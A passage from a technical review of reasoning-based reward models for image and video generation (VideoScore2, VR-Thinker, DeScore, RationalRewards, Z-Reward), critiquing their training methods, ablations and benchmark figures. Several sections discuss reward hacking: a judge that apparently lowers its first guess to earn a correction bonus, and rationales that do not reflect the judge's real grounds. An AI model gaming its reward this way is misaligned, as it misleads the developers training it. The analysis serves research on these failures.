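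VideoScore2's performance on its own test set peaked after about 300 steps of reinforcement learning and then declined. Skipping the supervised stage made the judge worse at matching human scores but better on both of the paper's pairwise preference tests, so the value of a supervised cold start depends on what the judge is for.

Their rationales have a different origin from the others. Fifteen annotators scored videos and added short comments such as "Low resolution, brightness is unstable". Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, received the comments and sampled frames but not the scores. It expanded the comments into full assessments and gave its own scores. In a check of 14,853 scores, Claude's matched the human score 32% of the time and was one point off another 52%. The team kept the human score if the gap was at most one point, averaged the two if it was two points, and had Claude start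 again if it was larger. GPT-5-mini then edited the text wherever it didn't fit the final score, such as by changing "slight blur" to "noticeable blur".

### Looking at the video again

Most judges receive all their visual input at the start. For video, this means a few frames, because each one takes up around 500 tokens. VR-Thinker starts with eight frames, or about 4,000 tokens, roughly ten times the length of one block of its reasoning. If a dog disappears after one frame and returns before the next, a judge cannot detect this by reasoning about those frames.

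VR-Thinker can ask for more frames. It writes a first assessment, a provisional verdict and how confident it is, then requests frames by position, and the software adds them to the input. To save space, the software removes them again after a set number of rounds. Before they go, the judge writes a "snapshot", a short note of what they showed. The total visual input stays at about

(initial frames + rounds kept · frames per request) · tokens per frame

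If each request brings eight frames and they stay for one round, the frames take up (8 + 8) · 500 = 8,000 tokens, however many requests the judge makes. But a mistake in a snapshot is harder to correct, because the judge has to request the frames again to see them.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the choice of frames matters by replacing the frames the judge requested with random ones from the same video. Accuracy fell clearly, which is good evidence that the verdict depends on which frames the judge requests. Few of the other training papers include an equally direct test.

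Training the judge to use the tool required extra rewards. Reasoning in text alone works for many pairs, and a badly formed request loses points, so a judge in training tends to stop requesting frames. The team added a small bonus for responses that request frames, but the bonus applies only while fewer than 20% of the responses to a given pair do so. They preferred this to a permanent bonus, which might lead the judge to request frames just to earn the bonus.

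They also reward the judge for improving its verdict as it goes. If r₁ is the accuracy reward for its first provisional verdict and rₜ the one for its last, the bonus is

k · [(r₂ − r₁) + (r₃ − r₂) + … + (rₜ − rₜ₋₁)] = k · (rₜ − r₁)

The intermediate terms cancel. With k = 0.2, the setting Wang and colleagues chose, the accuracy reward and bonus add up to 1.2 · rₜ − 0.2 · r₁. A judge that is right from start to finish gets 1.0, while one that starts out completely wrong and then corrects itself gets 1.2, so a bad first guess increases the total reward. Wang and colleagues found that a larger k didn't help, and suspect that the judge learns to stay neutral early on so that it can gain more later. If they are right, the reward model is itself reward hacking during training.

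### Reasoning that convinces another model

The rewards described so far depend on the verdict, the format or the use of tools. Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, also reward reasoning that supports the verdict. They had trained a 7-billion-parameter judge with GRPO, rewarding correct verdicts, and found that it sometimes argued for one image and chose the other. A separate language model found contradictions in 10.1% of the judge's responses.

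Their solution is a *listener*, a second VLM that doesn't change during training. It receives the images, the prompt and the judge's reasoning with the final answer removed, and computes a probability p for the image that people preferred. The judge's reward is

r = format + 0.5 · correct + 0.5 · max(0, p − 0.5)

where "format" and "correct" are each 0 or 1. A correct verdict whose reasoning brings the listener to p = 0.9 earns 1.7. A correct verdict with reasoning that leaves the listener at 0.4 earns 1.5. If the reasoning points to the right image (p = 0.8) but the judge then picks the wrong one, it earns 1.15. The listener can add at most 0.25, so a correct verdict always counts for more than a persuasive argument.

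With the listener, contradictions fell modestly, to 8.3%. The listener appears to be the same model the judge was trained from, so the two probably miss many of the same errors, and both will accept a false claim that neither can check against the image. The listener also sees the images, so it may reach a high p with little help from the reasoning.

### Separate training for the reasoning and the score

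GRPO gives one advantage to a whole response. Suppose a judge describes a video accurately for 500 words and then writes a 3 where a 4 was right. If the other responses did better, every one of its good observations becomes less likely, along with the wrong number. A careless description followed by a lucky 4 becomes more likely in full. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem: the reward doesn't show which part of the response earned it. In simplified form, the update from one response is

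update ∝ A · Σ ∇ log π(token | input, earlier tokens)

where A is the advantage, π is the probability the judge gives to each token, and the sum runs over all T tokens. The score is one or two of those tokens. Over many responses the accidents average out, but that takes a lot of data.

In the DeScore paper, Wang and colleagues try to prove that the problem gets worse as responses get longer. They argue that each term in the sum averages to zero given the tokens before it, so the variances of the terms add up and the variance of the update grows at least in proportion to T. But the proof treats A as independent of the tokens. If it were, the average update would be zero and the judge would learn nothing. The proof also omits the division by response length in their training loss. Their experiments are somewhat better evidence. When a judge learned reasoning and verdict together through GRPO,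 its accuracy fluctuated during training, while a judge trained with the Bradley-Terry loss improved smoothly. But the second judge wrote no reasoning, so the loss was not the only difference.

DeScore gives the two parts separate losses, which its regression head makes possible.

In the first stage, Qwen3-VL-8B, the model DeScore starts from, writes a rationale for each video, and the team keeps those that agree with the human preference. The whole model then trains on pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, with some of the rationales hidden at random. The filtered rationales nearly always point to the right video, so without this masking a head could do well in training by relying on the text and ignoring the video. Later, when the judge writes its own rationales, some will be wrong. Masking raised accuracy on the team's own test pairs from 61.5% to 65.6%. After masking, the tokens that the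 query token attended to most also included more video tokens.

In the second stage, DeScore writes eight rationales for each video and trains on both losses at once:

L = L_GRPO + 0.005 · L_BT

The GRPO part rewards the rationale for its format, its length, and the share of its five grades that match the reference grades. The reference grades appear to come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, while human annotators supplied the preferences. The Bradley-Terry part compares the scores of the preferred and the rejected video, averaged over the eight rationales. If a rationale has all its grades right but the head's score is too low, GRPO can reinforce the rationale while the Bradley-Terry loss pushes the score up.

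Both losses were necessary. When the team trained the second stage with GRPO alone, accuracy on one outside benchmark was 64.8%, compared with 76.8% with both losses. The rationales had kept changing during training, but the head had not adapted to the changes, a problem Wang and colleagues call reward drift.

The separation is only partial. Both losses update the same network, and all the tokens in a rationale share one reward, so a sharp observation and padding get equal credit. The length reward even encourages padding, because in the formula it jumps from 0.6 to 1 at a length of 2,000 and never falls after that, although Wang and colleagues say that it discourages excessive length.

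### Does the rationale give the judge's actual grounds?

The teacher in PARROT explained an annotator's choice between two images without access to the annotator's reasons. Suppose the annotator chose the left image for its lighting and the teacher writes about the malformed hand in the right one. The rationale passes the filter because a reader can tell from it which image won. Wang and colleagues define an explanation this way, as text that contains enough information to predict the choice. Many different texts can meet that standard for the same pair, and the annotator's reason can't be identified from the preference label.

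The single-image step goes further by forbidding the teacher to mention the comparison it was given, so the student learns from assessments that only appear independent. VideoScore2 stays closer to human reasons because it builds on the annotators' own comments. But when GPT-5-mini changes a "slight" blur to a "noticeable" one, it does so because of the score, without another look at the video.

It is still unclear whether the trained judge uses its written justifications to reach a verdict. The student gets no hint, and in the comparison format it writes its justifications before its verdict, so the verdict can depend on them even though the student learned from explanations written after the fact. The network may also pick a winner as soon as it processes the images and then write text to match. Both kinds of judge would produce the same responses, so reading the rationales wouldn't tell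 them apart.

What can tell them apart is to change the rationale and see whether the verdict changes. Gambashidze and colleagues did this with 5,139 image pairs on which people largely agreed. They replaced the judge's entire reasoning with the sentence "I have finished thinking" and measured accuracy again:

| Judge | With its own reasoning | With the fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on correct verdicts | 72% | 73% |
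| Trained with the listener as well | 76% | 70% |

The margin of error is 1.2 points. The first judge did just as well without its reasoning, so its rationales added nothing measurable to its accuracy on these pairs. The listener-trained judge lost 6 points without its reasoning, so its reasoning did influence its verdicts. Both judges started from the same model and wrote their reasoning before scoring, so the difference came from the training reward, and writing the reasoning first is not enough to make the score depend on it.

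This bears on the claim that RationalRewards is harder to hack because it has to justify its scores, but Wang and colleagues report no such replacement test for it. Its student was never trained with a listener or any other reward for making the score follow from the text, but it saw tens of thousands of examples in which the score and the text agreed. Replacing its rationales with a fixed sentence, or with the rationale for another image, would be an easy way to test whether those examples were enough to make its scores follow from its rationales.

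## Does reasoning make the judgments more accurate?

Studies that compare preference accuracy with and without reasoning have found conflicting results. DeScore and the Z-Reward teacher were both more accurate when they reasoned before scoring. In *UniWorld-V2*, however, a VLM agreed with people on 63% of pairs when it reasoned first and 75% when it scored directly.

Few of these comparisons change only the reasoning. DeScore's first training stage keeps the VLM and the training data the same. *UniWorld-V2* does too, because it uses a VLM with no preference training. The Z-Reward comparison keeps the VLM and the human scores the same but changes the training objective. Most of the others change several things at once.

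### What the benchmarks contain

Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2) tests reward models on tasks that combine text and images, including text-to-image generation and image editing. Wang and colleagues took the grading dimensions of RationalRewards from the MMRB2 project's taxonomy, which may give their model a small advantage on this benchmark.

GenAI-Bench has separate pairs for text-to-image generation, editing and video. Its video part has about 1,900 pairs of low-resolution clips, each 2 to 2.5 seconds long, from 10 early generators. VideoGen-Bench has 26,500 pairs of longer, sharper clips, which 12 newer generators made from 420 prompts. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a paper on reward models for several kinds of media, calls it VideoGen-RewardBench and credits it to Liu and colleagues, who also built the scalar model VideoReward. The benchmark's labels cover visual quality, motion quality and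 fit to the prompt, but Wang and colleagues used only the last of these when they tested DeScore on it.

Random guessing gives 50% accuracy if a benchmark leaves out ties. Accuracy falls sharply if ties count as a third answer, because the reward model must also identify which pairs of videos people considered equal. VideoReward gets 72.8% on GenAI-Bench without ties and 49.4% with them. For the two public benchmarks, the DeScore figures below leave out ties.

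For images, the RationalRewards paper gives these accuracies, in percent:

| Model | MMRB2, text-to-image | MMRB2, editing | GenAI-Bench, text-to-image | GenAI-Bench, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 73.1 | 80.5 |
| RationalRewards (8B) | 64.2 | 70.3 | 69.8 | 80.1 |
| Its teacher, Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 66.9 | 76.3 |
| Same 8B student, direct distillation | 57.4 | 65.6 | 59.3 | 62.8 |
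| Same 8B student, untrained | 59.4 | 61.7 | 55.1 | 50.1 |

*ReasonEdit* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher figure for GenAI-Bench editing, 83.9%. Its model writes a rationale, but a regression head computes the score from the network's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the first word of the rationale, so the rationale can't affect the score.

The two papers' figures are not comparable, though. Gemini 2.5 Flash gets 73.0% on GenAI-Bench editing in the RationalRewards paper and 57.0% in *ReasonEdit*. Treating ties differently could produce a gap that large. Yet both papers give exactly 65.72% for EditReward, a scalar model for editing, so at least one of them probably copied that figure from elsewhere and compared it with results measured differently. If the RationalRewards paper did this, its 14-point lead over EditReward on this benchmark is weak evidence that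 its model is more accurate.

### DeScore with and without a rationale

For DeScore's first stage, Wang and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on the same 22,000 video pairs, with the same Bradley-Terry loss and the same settings. One version scored from the video and the prompt alone, while the other also used a rationale. The rationale raised accuracy from 58.8% to 61.5% on the team's own test pairs, from 58.5% to 63.6% on GenAI-Bench, and from 58.9% to 65.4% on VideoGen-Bench. Help from a stronger VLM can't explain the gains, because Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the training rationales for this stage.

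The smallest gain, 2.7 points on the team's own test set, could be chance. That set has 1,469 pairs, so the gain amounts to about 40 pairs, and each accuracy has a margin of error of around 2.5 points. The 6.5-point gain on VideoGen-Bench would be unlikely to arise by chance, even if each of the 420 prompts counted as a single observation. That stricter count matters because the pairs aren't independent, since 12 generators give 66 possible pairs per prompt and the same clip can appear in 11 of them.

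Hiding some of the rationales during training raised accuracy further, to 68.5% on GenAI-Bench and 67.2% on VideoGen-Bench. The resulting model learned to score both with and without a rationale, but the ablation doesn't compare its accuracy both ways, which would show directly what the rationale contributes.

The version without reasoning is also a weak baseline. VideoReward has a similar design and an older VLM, yet it reaches 72.2% on VideoGen-Bench, 13 points more than that version. Liu and colleagues had collected 182,000 video pairs, about eight times as many as DeScore used. Wang and colleagues found that their version without reasoning needs much more data to reach comparable accuracy. A rationale may therefore partly make up for scarce preference data by describing differences that the network would otherwise need many more labels to learn. The ablation stops at 22,000 pairs, so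 it is unclear how much of the gain would remain at 182,000.

### Why a scalar model beat earlier reasoning models

VideoReward also beats the reasoning models for video that came before DeScore. On VideoGen-Bench, UnifiedReward-Think reaches 58.2%, and VideoScore2 reaches 49.7%, which is no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues call 58.2% the best result for a generative baseline, but their table lists VisionReward, which predicts its score without reasoning, at 61.1%.

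VideoReward, a scalar model, beats the best of the earlier reasoning models by 14 points on this test, but the test suits it unusually well. VideoReward has a separate score for fit to the prompt, which is the only quality that counted, and the group that trained the model also built the benchmark. Wang and colleagues apparently used UnifiedReward-Think's overall verdict, which also reflects how good the video looks. VideoReward's lead over UnifiedReward-Think shrinks to 1.9 points on GenAI-Bench, which another group built.

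Equal scores may have hurt VideoScore2. A reward model that writes a 4 for both videos hasn't picked either one. Suppose it gives equal scores on 30% of pairs and picks correctly on 70% of the rest. If equal scores count as errors, its accuracy is

0.7 · 0.7 = 49%

even though its judgment is well above chance. The fault would then lie in the coarse scores rather than in the reasoning. Wang and colleagues show a case in which generative models give both videos the same score and DeScore's regression head still separates them.

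UnifiedReward-Think is easier to compare with UnifiedReward, an earlier model from largely the same group that scores without reasoning first. The reasoning model is 2.3 points more accurate on GenAI-Bench and 1.8 points more accurate on VideoGen-Bench. This modest gain may have causes other than reasoning, since the newer model also had additional training and takes both videos as input at once.

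The finished DeScore model overtakes VideoReward on VideoGen-Bench by 4.6 points, with 76.8%. But it also has a newer VLM, a second stage of training and detailed grades from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the lead can't be credited to reasoning alone.

### When the training objective changes too

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3.5, a VLM, in several ways on their own annotated images. In supervised training, the VLM learns to output the human score directly. With GRPO, it writes a rationale first. They tested two sizes of the VLM on held-out images that several people had scored:

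| Training | Reasons before scoring? | Accuracy, 27B | Accuracy, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 74.4% | 65.6% |
| Supervised | No | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| RewardDance method | No | 84.3% | 78.2% |
| GRPO | Yes | 86.0% | 77.0% |
| GRPO with direct score training | Yes | 89.6% | 84.0% |

At 27 billion parameters, GRPO with reasoning beats supervised training by 4.7 points and the RewardDance method by only 1.8. The RewardDance version is a VLM trained on justifications that Qwen-3.6-Max wrote after the fact, and it doesn't reason before it scores. At 9 billion parameters, the RewardDance version beats GRPO by 1.1 points.

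According to Jin and colleagues, the reversal occurred because GRPO left each VLM to discover useful reasoning for itself, and the smaller one reasons too poorly to discover much. This is plausible, and it would mean that the value of reasoning depends on how capable the VLM already is, which would make results from a single model size hard to generalise.

The bottom two rows of the table both involve reasoning, so the difference between them comes from the training objective. Training the score probabilities and the gaps between scores directly on human scores adds 3.5 points at 27 billion parameters and 6.9 at 9 billion, where GRPO and supervised training differ by only 2.4. The objective can therefore change accuracy as much as reasoning supposedly does, so part of the 4.7 points may come from GRPO's reward. The comparison doesn't include a model trained with the same direct losses but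 without reasoning, which would help separate the two effects.

Most of the errors are on pairs of images with similar human scores. When the scores differ by more than half a point, the supervised 27B model picks the right image 96.4% of the time, and GRPO raises this to 98.3%.

The DeScore paper reports a larger gap in a similar comparison. Wang and colleagues used supervised learning and GRPO to train a version that writes its reasoning and then picks the better of two videos. It was 9.5 to 12.3 points more accurate than the version that scores without reasoning, which they take as a sign that scoring without reasoning generalises poorly. But the reasoning version also learned from Gemini 2.5 Pro's rationales, saw extra data during GRPO, and judged the two videos together. In the controlled comparison, a rationale added 2.7 to 6.5 points on the same test sets, which suggests that these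 other changes account for about half of the larger gap, or more.

### RationalRewards against direct distillation

RationalRewards scores higher than its direct-distillation control on every test in the table above, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to its structured rationales. But the control appears to write assessments too, so the comparison does not test reasoning against no reasoning.

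It does show that imitating a strong VLM's assessments isn't enough. On MMRB2 text-to-image, direct distillation lowered the student's score by 2 points. But RationalRewards outperforms its teacher on every test in the table above, by 0.1 to 3.8 points, which would be unlikely if it had only copied the teacher. The human preferences are the most likely source of the extra accuracy.

The comparisons with scalar models are less controlled. Wang and colleagues also trained RationalRewards from the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B to show that the newer VLM was not responsible for the results. They say this version still exceeds earlier scalar models, but in their table it scores 66.4% on GenAI-Bench text-to-image, below the 67.9% of UnifiedReward, which they count as scalar. On MMRB2 editing, it beats EditReward 68.5% to 67.2%. This is about the closest the table comes to a fair comparison, because the two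 models are similar in size and the editing pairs for RationalRewards come from EditReward's dataset, but only RationalRewards had a 32-billion-parameter teacher.

A better control would train the same 8-billion-parameter VLM on the same filtered pairs with a regression head and no text.

### When an untrained VLM reasons first

The clearest result against reasoning comes from *UniWorld-V2*. Li, Liu and colleagues produced 800 edited images from 200 combinations of an image and an instruction. Annotators compared edits of the same image, and a label counted only if enough of them agreed. A VLM then rated each edit, either immediately or after what the prompt called a "concise" reasoning process, and the researchers read its score in two ways:

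| | Parsed score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 60.8% | 74.7% |
| With reasoning | 62.4% | 63.4% |

The best of these also beat UnifiedReward, a trained reward model, which got 65.5%.

The paper doesn't give the number of pairs, but it is probably 194. To two decimal places, all six accuracies in the comparison match whole numbers of correct answers out of 194. They would also fit 388 pairs, but only if all six counts were even, which is unlikely. With 194 pairs, each accuracy has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points. For parsed scores, the gain with reasoning is only three pairs, and the scale without reasoning started at 1 instead of 0, so the gain is not evidence that reasoning improves accuracy.

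In the expected-score column, the number of pairs judged correctly falls by 22, from 145 to 123. The probability of a gap this large arising by chance depends on how often the two versions fail on the same pairs. If they never do, it would happen about one time in twenty, and with any normal overlap it would be rarer. Reasoning probably did lower accuracy here, but 11 points may overstate the effect, because the researchers tried several methods and the comparison uses the one that did best.

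Li and colleagues argue that once the VLM has written a flawed account of the edit, it relies on that account and pays less attention to small visual details. If this were the main cause, parsed scores should have gotten worse too, but they didn't.

Overconfidence fits the table better. Switching from parsed to expected scores gains 27 pairs without reasoning but only 2 with it. That would be expected if the rationale has already determined the rating, because the expected score is then hardly finer than the parsed one. The VLM may judge the edits just as well as it does without reasoning, but the score no longer shows which of two similar edits it slightly favours.

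Averaging the expected scores from several rationales for each edit would help distinguish the two explanations. If the problem is the VLM's overconfidence in a single rationale, averaging should recover much of the lost accuracy. If the rationales systematically mislead the VLM, averaging would help little.

### Less bias but more noise

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MT-EditFlow*, a study of image editing over several turns, also used an untrained VLM and came to a more favourable view of reasoning. They had Qwen3-VL-8B rate edits from 1 to 5, either directly or after an analysis. With the analysis, its average rating for poor edits was closer to 1, where it belongs. Without it, the VLM sometimes gave poor edits high ratings and misjudged obviously good ones. The ratings also varied more when the VLM reasoned, at every sampling temperature they tried. (Temperature controls how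 much randomness goes into the choice of each token.)

They conclude that reasoning brings the ratings closer to human judgment, with less bias and more variance. But they report no preference accuracy, and less bias doesn't guarantee a better ranking. If the errors in two ratings are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the chance that the better edit gets the higher rating is

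P = Φ(gap / (s · √2))

where "gap" is the difference between the two edits' average ratings and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that without reasoning a good and a poor edit average 3.5 and 2.5, with s = 0.4. The better edit then wins 96% of the time. Suppose that with reasoning they average 4 and 2, which is closer to what people would give, but s rises to 1. The better edit now wins only 92% of the time. Averaging four ratings halves s and brings the figure above 99%, at four times the cost.

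So the findings of Huang and colleagues and of *UniWorld-V2* can both be right. Reasoning may help a VLM recognise failed edits and still make it worse at choosing between two decent ones when it rates each only once. The examples in *MT-EditFlow* are mostly clear successes and failures, while four edits from the same instruction will often be close in quality.

### Does training remove the problem?

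Wang and colleagues also observed that VLMs without preference training can give very different scores to two images of similar quality. They report that training on preferences made RationalRewards' scores steadier. If so, results from untrained VLMs may be weak evidence about reward models that have learned to reason about preferences.

Z-Reward supports this view. Jin and colleagues take the expected score after the rationale, as *UniWorld-V2* did in the version that lost accuracy, but they also train the model on that score. If people gave an image a 4, a rationale that leads the model to put all the probability on 5 gets a lower reward than one that leads it to split the probability between 4 and 5, so training discourages misplaced certainty. DeScore avoids the problem by taking its score from a regression head. In both cases, the models with reasoning were more accurate than those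 without it.

Once a judge has been trained, however, its accuracy may not depend on the reasoning it writes. In Gambashidze and colleagues' study, a judge trained on correct verdicts was just as accurate when a fixed sentence replaced its reasoning. The same could be true of Z-Reward's teacher, the 27B model that combines GRPO with direct score training. Its 89.6% shows that a reward model trained to reason can be accurate, but without a similar replacement test, it is unclear how much of that depends on the rationale it writes when scoring an image.

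## Can the reasoning be dropped once the model has learned from it?

Reasoning takes a lot of computation when a reward model has to score every image that a generator makes during training. In tests by Jin and colleagues, 9-billion-parameter (9B) models that reasoned before scoring wrote about 750 tokens per score, while models that scored directly wrote one. Z-Reward gives each image four scores, for fit to the prompt, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility, so scoring 300 images would take about 900,000 tokens with reasoning and 1,200 without. The difference in time is proportionally smaller, because the VLM has to process the image and the prompt either way. But reasoning still adds time, because the VLM writes its tokens one after another and each needs another pass through the network.

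Written reasoning also blocks the gradient, which measures how a small change in each pixel would change the score. Such a change shifts the VLM's token probabilities smoothly, but the words chosen from those probabilities either stay the same or switch to different ones, so the text has no useful derivative. Developers can hold the rationale fixed and differentiate only the score that follows it, but that gradient leaves out how a different image would have changed the rationale.

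### A teacher that reasons

Jin and colleagues use a 27B teacher model that reasons before scoring, and they train a 9B student to reproduce the teacher's scores without the reasoning.

Jin and colleagues' annotators scored images from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. They used a guide with 15 to 20 example images for each score on each quality, and could compare images made from the same prompt. A reward model that scores one image at a time has neither the guide nor the other images. The guide's examples alone would take up about 307,200 tokens (4 qualities × 5 scores × 15 images × 1,024 tokens per image). Jin and colleagues therefore train the teacher directly on the human scores, so that it doesn't have to learn the annotators' scale by trial and error.

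The training uses pairs of images, A and B, with human scores h_A and h_B. The teacher writes several rationales for each image. After each one it gives a probability q(s) to every score s, which yields an expected score μ. GRPO rewards a rationale if μ is close to the human score, and also if the gap between the two images is about right:

r_gap = 1 − average of |(μ_A − μ_B) − (h_A − h_B)| / 4

For a rationale about A, the average runs over all the rationales about B. The 4 is the range of the scale.

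GRPO can only make some of the sampled responses more likely than others. Two direct losses also adjust the score probabilities that follow each rationale:

L_score = −log q(h)

L_gap = |(μ_A − μ_B) − (h_A − h_B)| / 4

L = L_GRPO + a · L_score + b · L_gap

Both direct losses are averages over the sampled rationales, and a and b are weights. Suppose people gave the images 4 and 3, and the teacher's expected scores are 4.6 and 3.2. A Bradley-Terry loss would keep widening the gap of 1.4 between these scores. L_gap pulls the gap back toward 1, and L_score moves probability onto 4 for the first image and onto 3 for the second.

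### A student that copies only the scores

For each image, the trained teacher writes a rationale ρ and produces its score distribution. The student sees the same prompt and image, and training minimises the KL divergence between the two distributions:

L_student = KL(q_teacher(s | prompt, image, quality, ρ) ‖ q_student(s | prompt, image, quality))

The student never has to write ρ or anything like it. It also learns more from each image than it would from a single human score, for example that a picture is probably a 4 but could be a 5.

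The teacher might write a different rationale on another try and give a different distribution. Since the student doesn't see the rationale, its best answer under this loss is the average:

q*(s) = Σ P(ρ | prompt, image, quality) · q_teacher(s | prompt, image, quality, ρ)

Suppose half of the teacher's rationales mention a sixth finger and lead to a score of 2, while the other half omit it and lead to a 4. Each call to the teacher returns 2 or 4, so estimating the expected score of 3 requires averaging many calls. An ideal student returns 3 every time with a single call.

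Averaging can improve accuracy a good deal. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Of Chains and Gains*, studied VLMs that rate image quality and found that averaging several ratings helped untrained models most. On kinds of images outside the training data, an untrained model's averaged ratings often matched a single rating from a model that had gone through reinforcement learning. This may be part of the reason that the Z-Reward student comes so close to its teacher:

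| Model | Writes reasoning before scoring? | Accuracy | Accuracy on clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27B teacher | Yes | 89.6% | 98.9% |
| 9B student, copies the teacher's scores | No | 88.6% | 98.0% |
| 9B, trained to reason for itself | Yes | 84.0% | 96.0% |
| 9B, learns the teacher's reasoning | Yes | 83.1% | 96.4% |
| 9B, trained on human scores | No | 74.6% | 84.0% |

Clear pairs are those whose human scores differ by more than half a point. The 9B model in the third row had the same training as the teacher, but it was 4.6 points less accurate than the student, which writes no reasoning.

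The model in the fourth row wrote its own rationales, and the teacher supplied feedback on each token:

A_t = log P_teacher(token) − log P_student(token)

A token gets a positive advantage when the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does. Jin and colleagues suggest that this worked less well because the teacher can only score rationales that the student can produce. If a small student model rarely identifies the decisive flaw, the teacher has few good rationales to reinforce.

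It is less certain that the student's accuracy comes from reasoning. Jin and colleagues did not train a comparison student on scores from a 27B teacher that had the same direct losses but never reasoned. The student does beat both of their 27B models that score without reasoning, so copying either one would probably not have made it as accurate. But the teacher's score sometimes depends more on the direct losses than on its rationale, and in those cases the student copies a score that reasoning did little to produce. Jin and colleagues tested on their own images and labels and, for copyright reasons, have not released the code.

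### Learning to explain as a second task

Developers can also train one model to score and to explain at the same time, then use only the scores. Yang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Reward Modeling*, did this for image editing with Qwen3-VL-8B. A regression head learns to rank edits while the same network learns to write critiques of them:

L = (1 − α) · L_rank + α · L_text

L_rank is a version of the Bradley-Terry loss that allows for uncertain scores, L_text is the usual next-token loss, and α is 0.7. GPT-5 wrote 200,000 critiques for training. For each one, it marked the edited regions and justified a score it had been given. The reward model generates no text when it scores an edit.

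To find out what kind of text helps, Yang and colleagues kept the images, preference labels and architecture the same and changed only the text. They also trained an image editor, OmniGen2, against most of the resulting reward models:

| Text in training | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 | Editor's gain, GEdit-Bench | Editor's gain, ImageEdit-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 65.2% | +0.82 | +0.23 |
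| Neutral captions | 82.3% | 67.1% | +0.89 | +0.32 |
| Critiques of the wrong images | 68.3% | 59.2% | +0.49 | +0.15 |
| Critiques written without the score | 84.0% | 68.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Critiques written to fit the score | 85.1% | 69.3% | +1.00 | +0.50 |

The first two columns of results give preference accuracy. The editor started at 6.42 on GEdit-Bench and 3.44 on ImageEdit-Bench.

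Critiques raised accuracy on EditReward-Bench by 5.9 points, but captions alone raised it by 3.1. So about half of the gain came from learning to describe the images and the edit. The rest may come from judging quality or from marking the edited regions, neither of which the captions did. Shuffling the critiques lowered accuracy by 10.9 points, so extra text is not useful in itself. But this test is harsh, because the model learned false things about the images from the shuffled critiques.

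GPT-5 chose correctly on only 75.5% of EditReward-Bench, less than the model trained without any text. Yet the critiques it wrote without seeing the human score raised the model's accuracy to 84.0%. Since GPT-5's own verdicts were less accurate than the model's, the critiques probably helped by pointing out details in the images.

The editor's larger gains are useful evidence because they come from training on the scores. When Yang and colleagues repeated the editor's training three times with the full method, the gains averaged 0.95 and 0.48, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.04. The advantage over a reward model trained without text is therefore modest on GEdit-Bench and clearer on ImageEdit-Bench. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether writing a critique before each score would have helped further.

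RewardDance reports a similar result. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned their reward model on written reasoning from a stronger VLM, and human ratings of how well Seedream 3.0's images matched their prompts rose from 81.6 to 83.6 out of 100. The reward model still gave its verdict before any reasoning, so any benefit must have come from the fine-tuning. The two-point gain is small for a test of 240 prompts, and some of it could be due to the stronger VLM's knowledge. Replacing the 8B reward model with a 26B one raised the same rating by 3.2 points.

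### Taking the reasoning away from a trained model

A more direct test is to train a model to reason and then stop it from doing so. Wang and colleagues did this with UnifiedReward-Think, and also trained a version with GRPO on answers alone. They measured accuracy on overall preference, leaving out ties (VideoGen-RewardBench is another name for VideoGen-Bench):

| Model | GenAI-Bench, images | GenAI-Bench, video | VideoGen-RewardBench |
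|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.9% | 77.2% | 79.3% |
| Trained on answers alone | 71.3% | 78.4% | 79.5% |
| Trained to reason, answers directly | 71.9% | 81.6% | 79.9% |
| Trained to reason, reasons first | 72.5% | 82.3% | 80.5% |

On GenAI-Bench video, training with reasoning raised accuracy by 5.1 points, and 4.4 of those points remained when the model answered without reasoning first. The gains on the other two tests were small, and at least half remained. The version trained on answers alone did worse, but it also skipped the two earlier training stages, so the lack of reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

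Song, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *RefReward-SR*, found that skipping the written reasoning barely reduced their reward model's agreement with human rankings. The model judges super-resolution, where a generator turns a small, blurry image into a sharp one. They trained it to write its reasoning inside a pair of tags, then inserted a finished reasoning block so that it went straight to the score. Agreement fell from 85.0% to 84.9% on familiar data and from 80.2% to 79.8% on unfamiliar data. They also used this faster mode when they trained the generator.

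Removing a rationale and replacing it with a wrong one can have very different effects. Li and colleagues tested both on VLMs that they had trained with reinforcement learning to rate distorted images. They measured rank correlation with human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

| Text before the score | Trained 7B model | Trained 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Its own rationale | 0.893 | 0.819 |
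| Meaningless filler of the same length | 0.893 | 0.806 |
| Its rationale for another image | 0.809 | 0.393 |

Both models performed nearly as well when filler replaced their rationales, so neither depended on the rationale's content. But when the rationale described another image, the 32B model's scores often followed the text and its correlation fell by more than half. With rationales that its untrained version wrote for the right image, the trained 32B model's correlation was 0.659, also well below its result with filler.

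*Reasoning as Representation* (2025) had reached a different conclusion about Q-Insight, another image-quality model trained with reinforcement learning. Excluding attention to the fixed prompt, 95% of Q-Insight's attention when it produced its score went to the reasoning it had just written. The paper concluded that the model now relied on the text instead of the image. Attention shows which tokens the model draws on, but not whether different words in the reasoning would have changed the score. The filler test checks this directly, so it is better evidence on whether a model needs its rationale.

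These findings don't cover every reasoning reward model. Gambashidze and colleagues' listener-trained judge, for example, lost accuracy without its reasoning. A model may need to check step by step whether an image matches a prompt about five objects in particular positions, though it may detect blur and noise at a glance. Developers who want to drop the reasoning should first test their model without it.

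### Does protection against hacking survive too?

The RationalRewards paper argues that a reward model is harder to exploit if it has to justify each score. But the Z-Reward student, Joint Reward Modeling and RewardDance all score without a justification and still seem to benefit from reasoning or explanations in training, so the need to justify each score can't be the whole cause of that benefit. If RationalRewards does resist hacking, it may be partly because its training taught it to notice more in an image.

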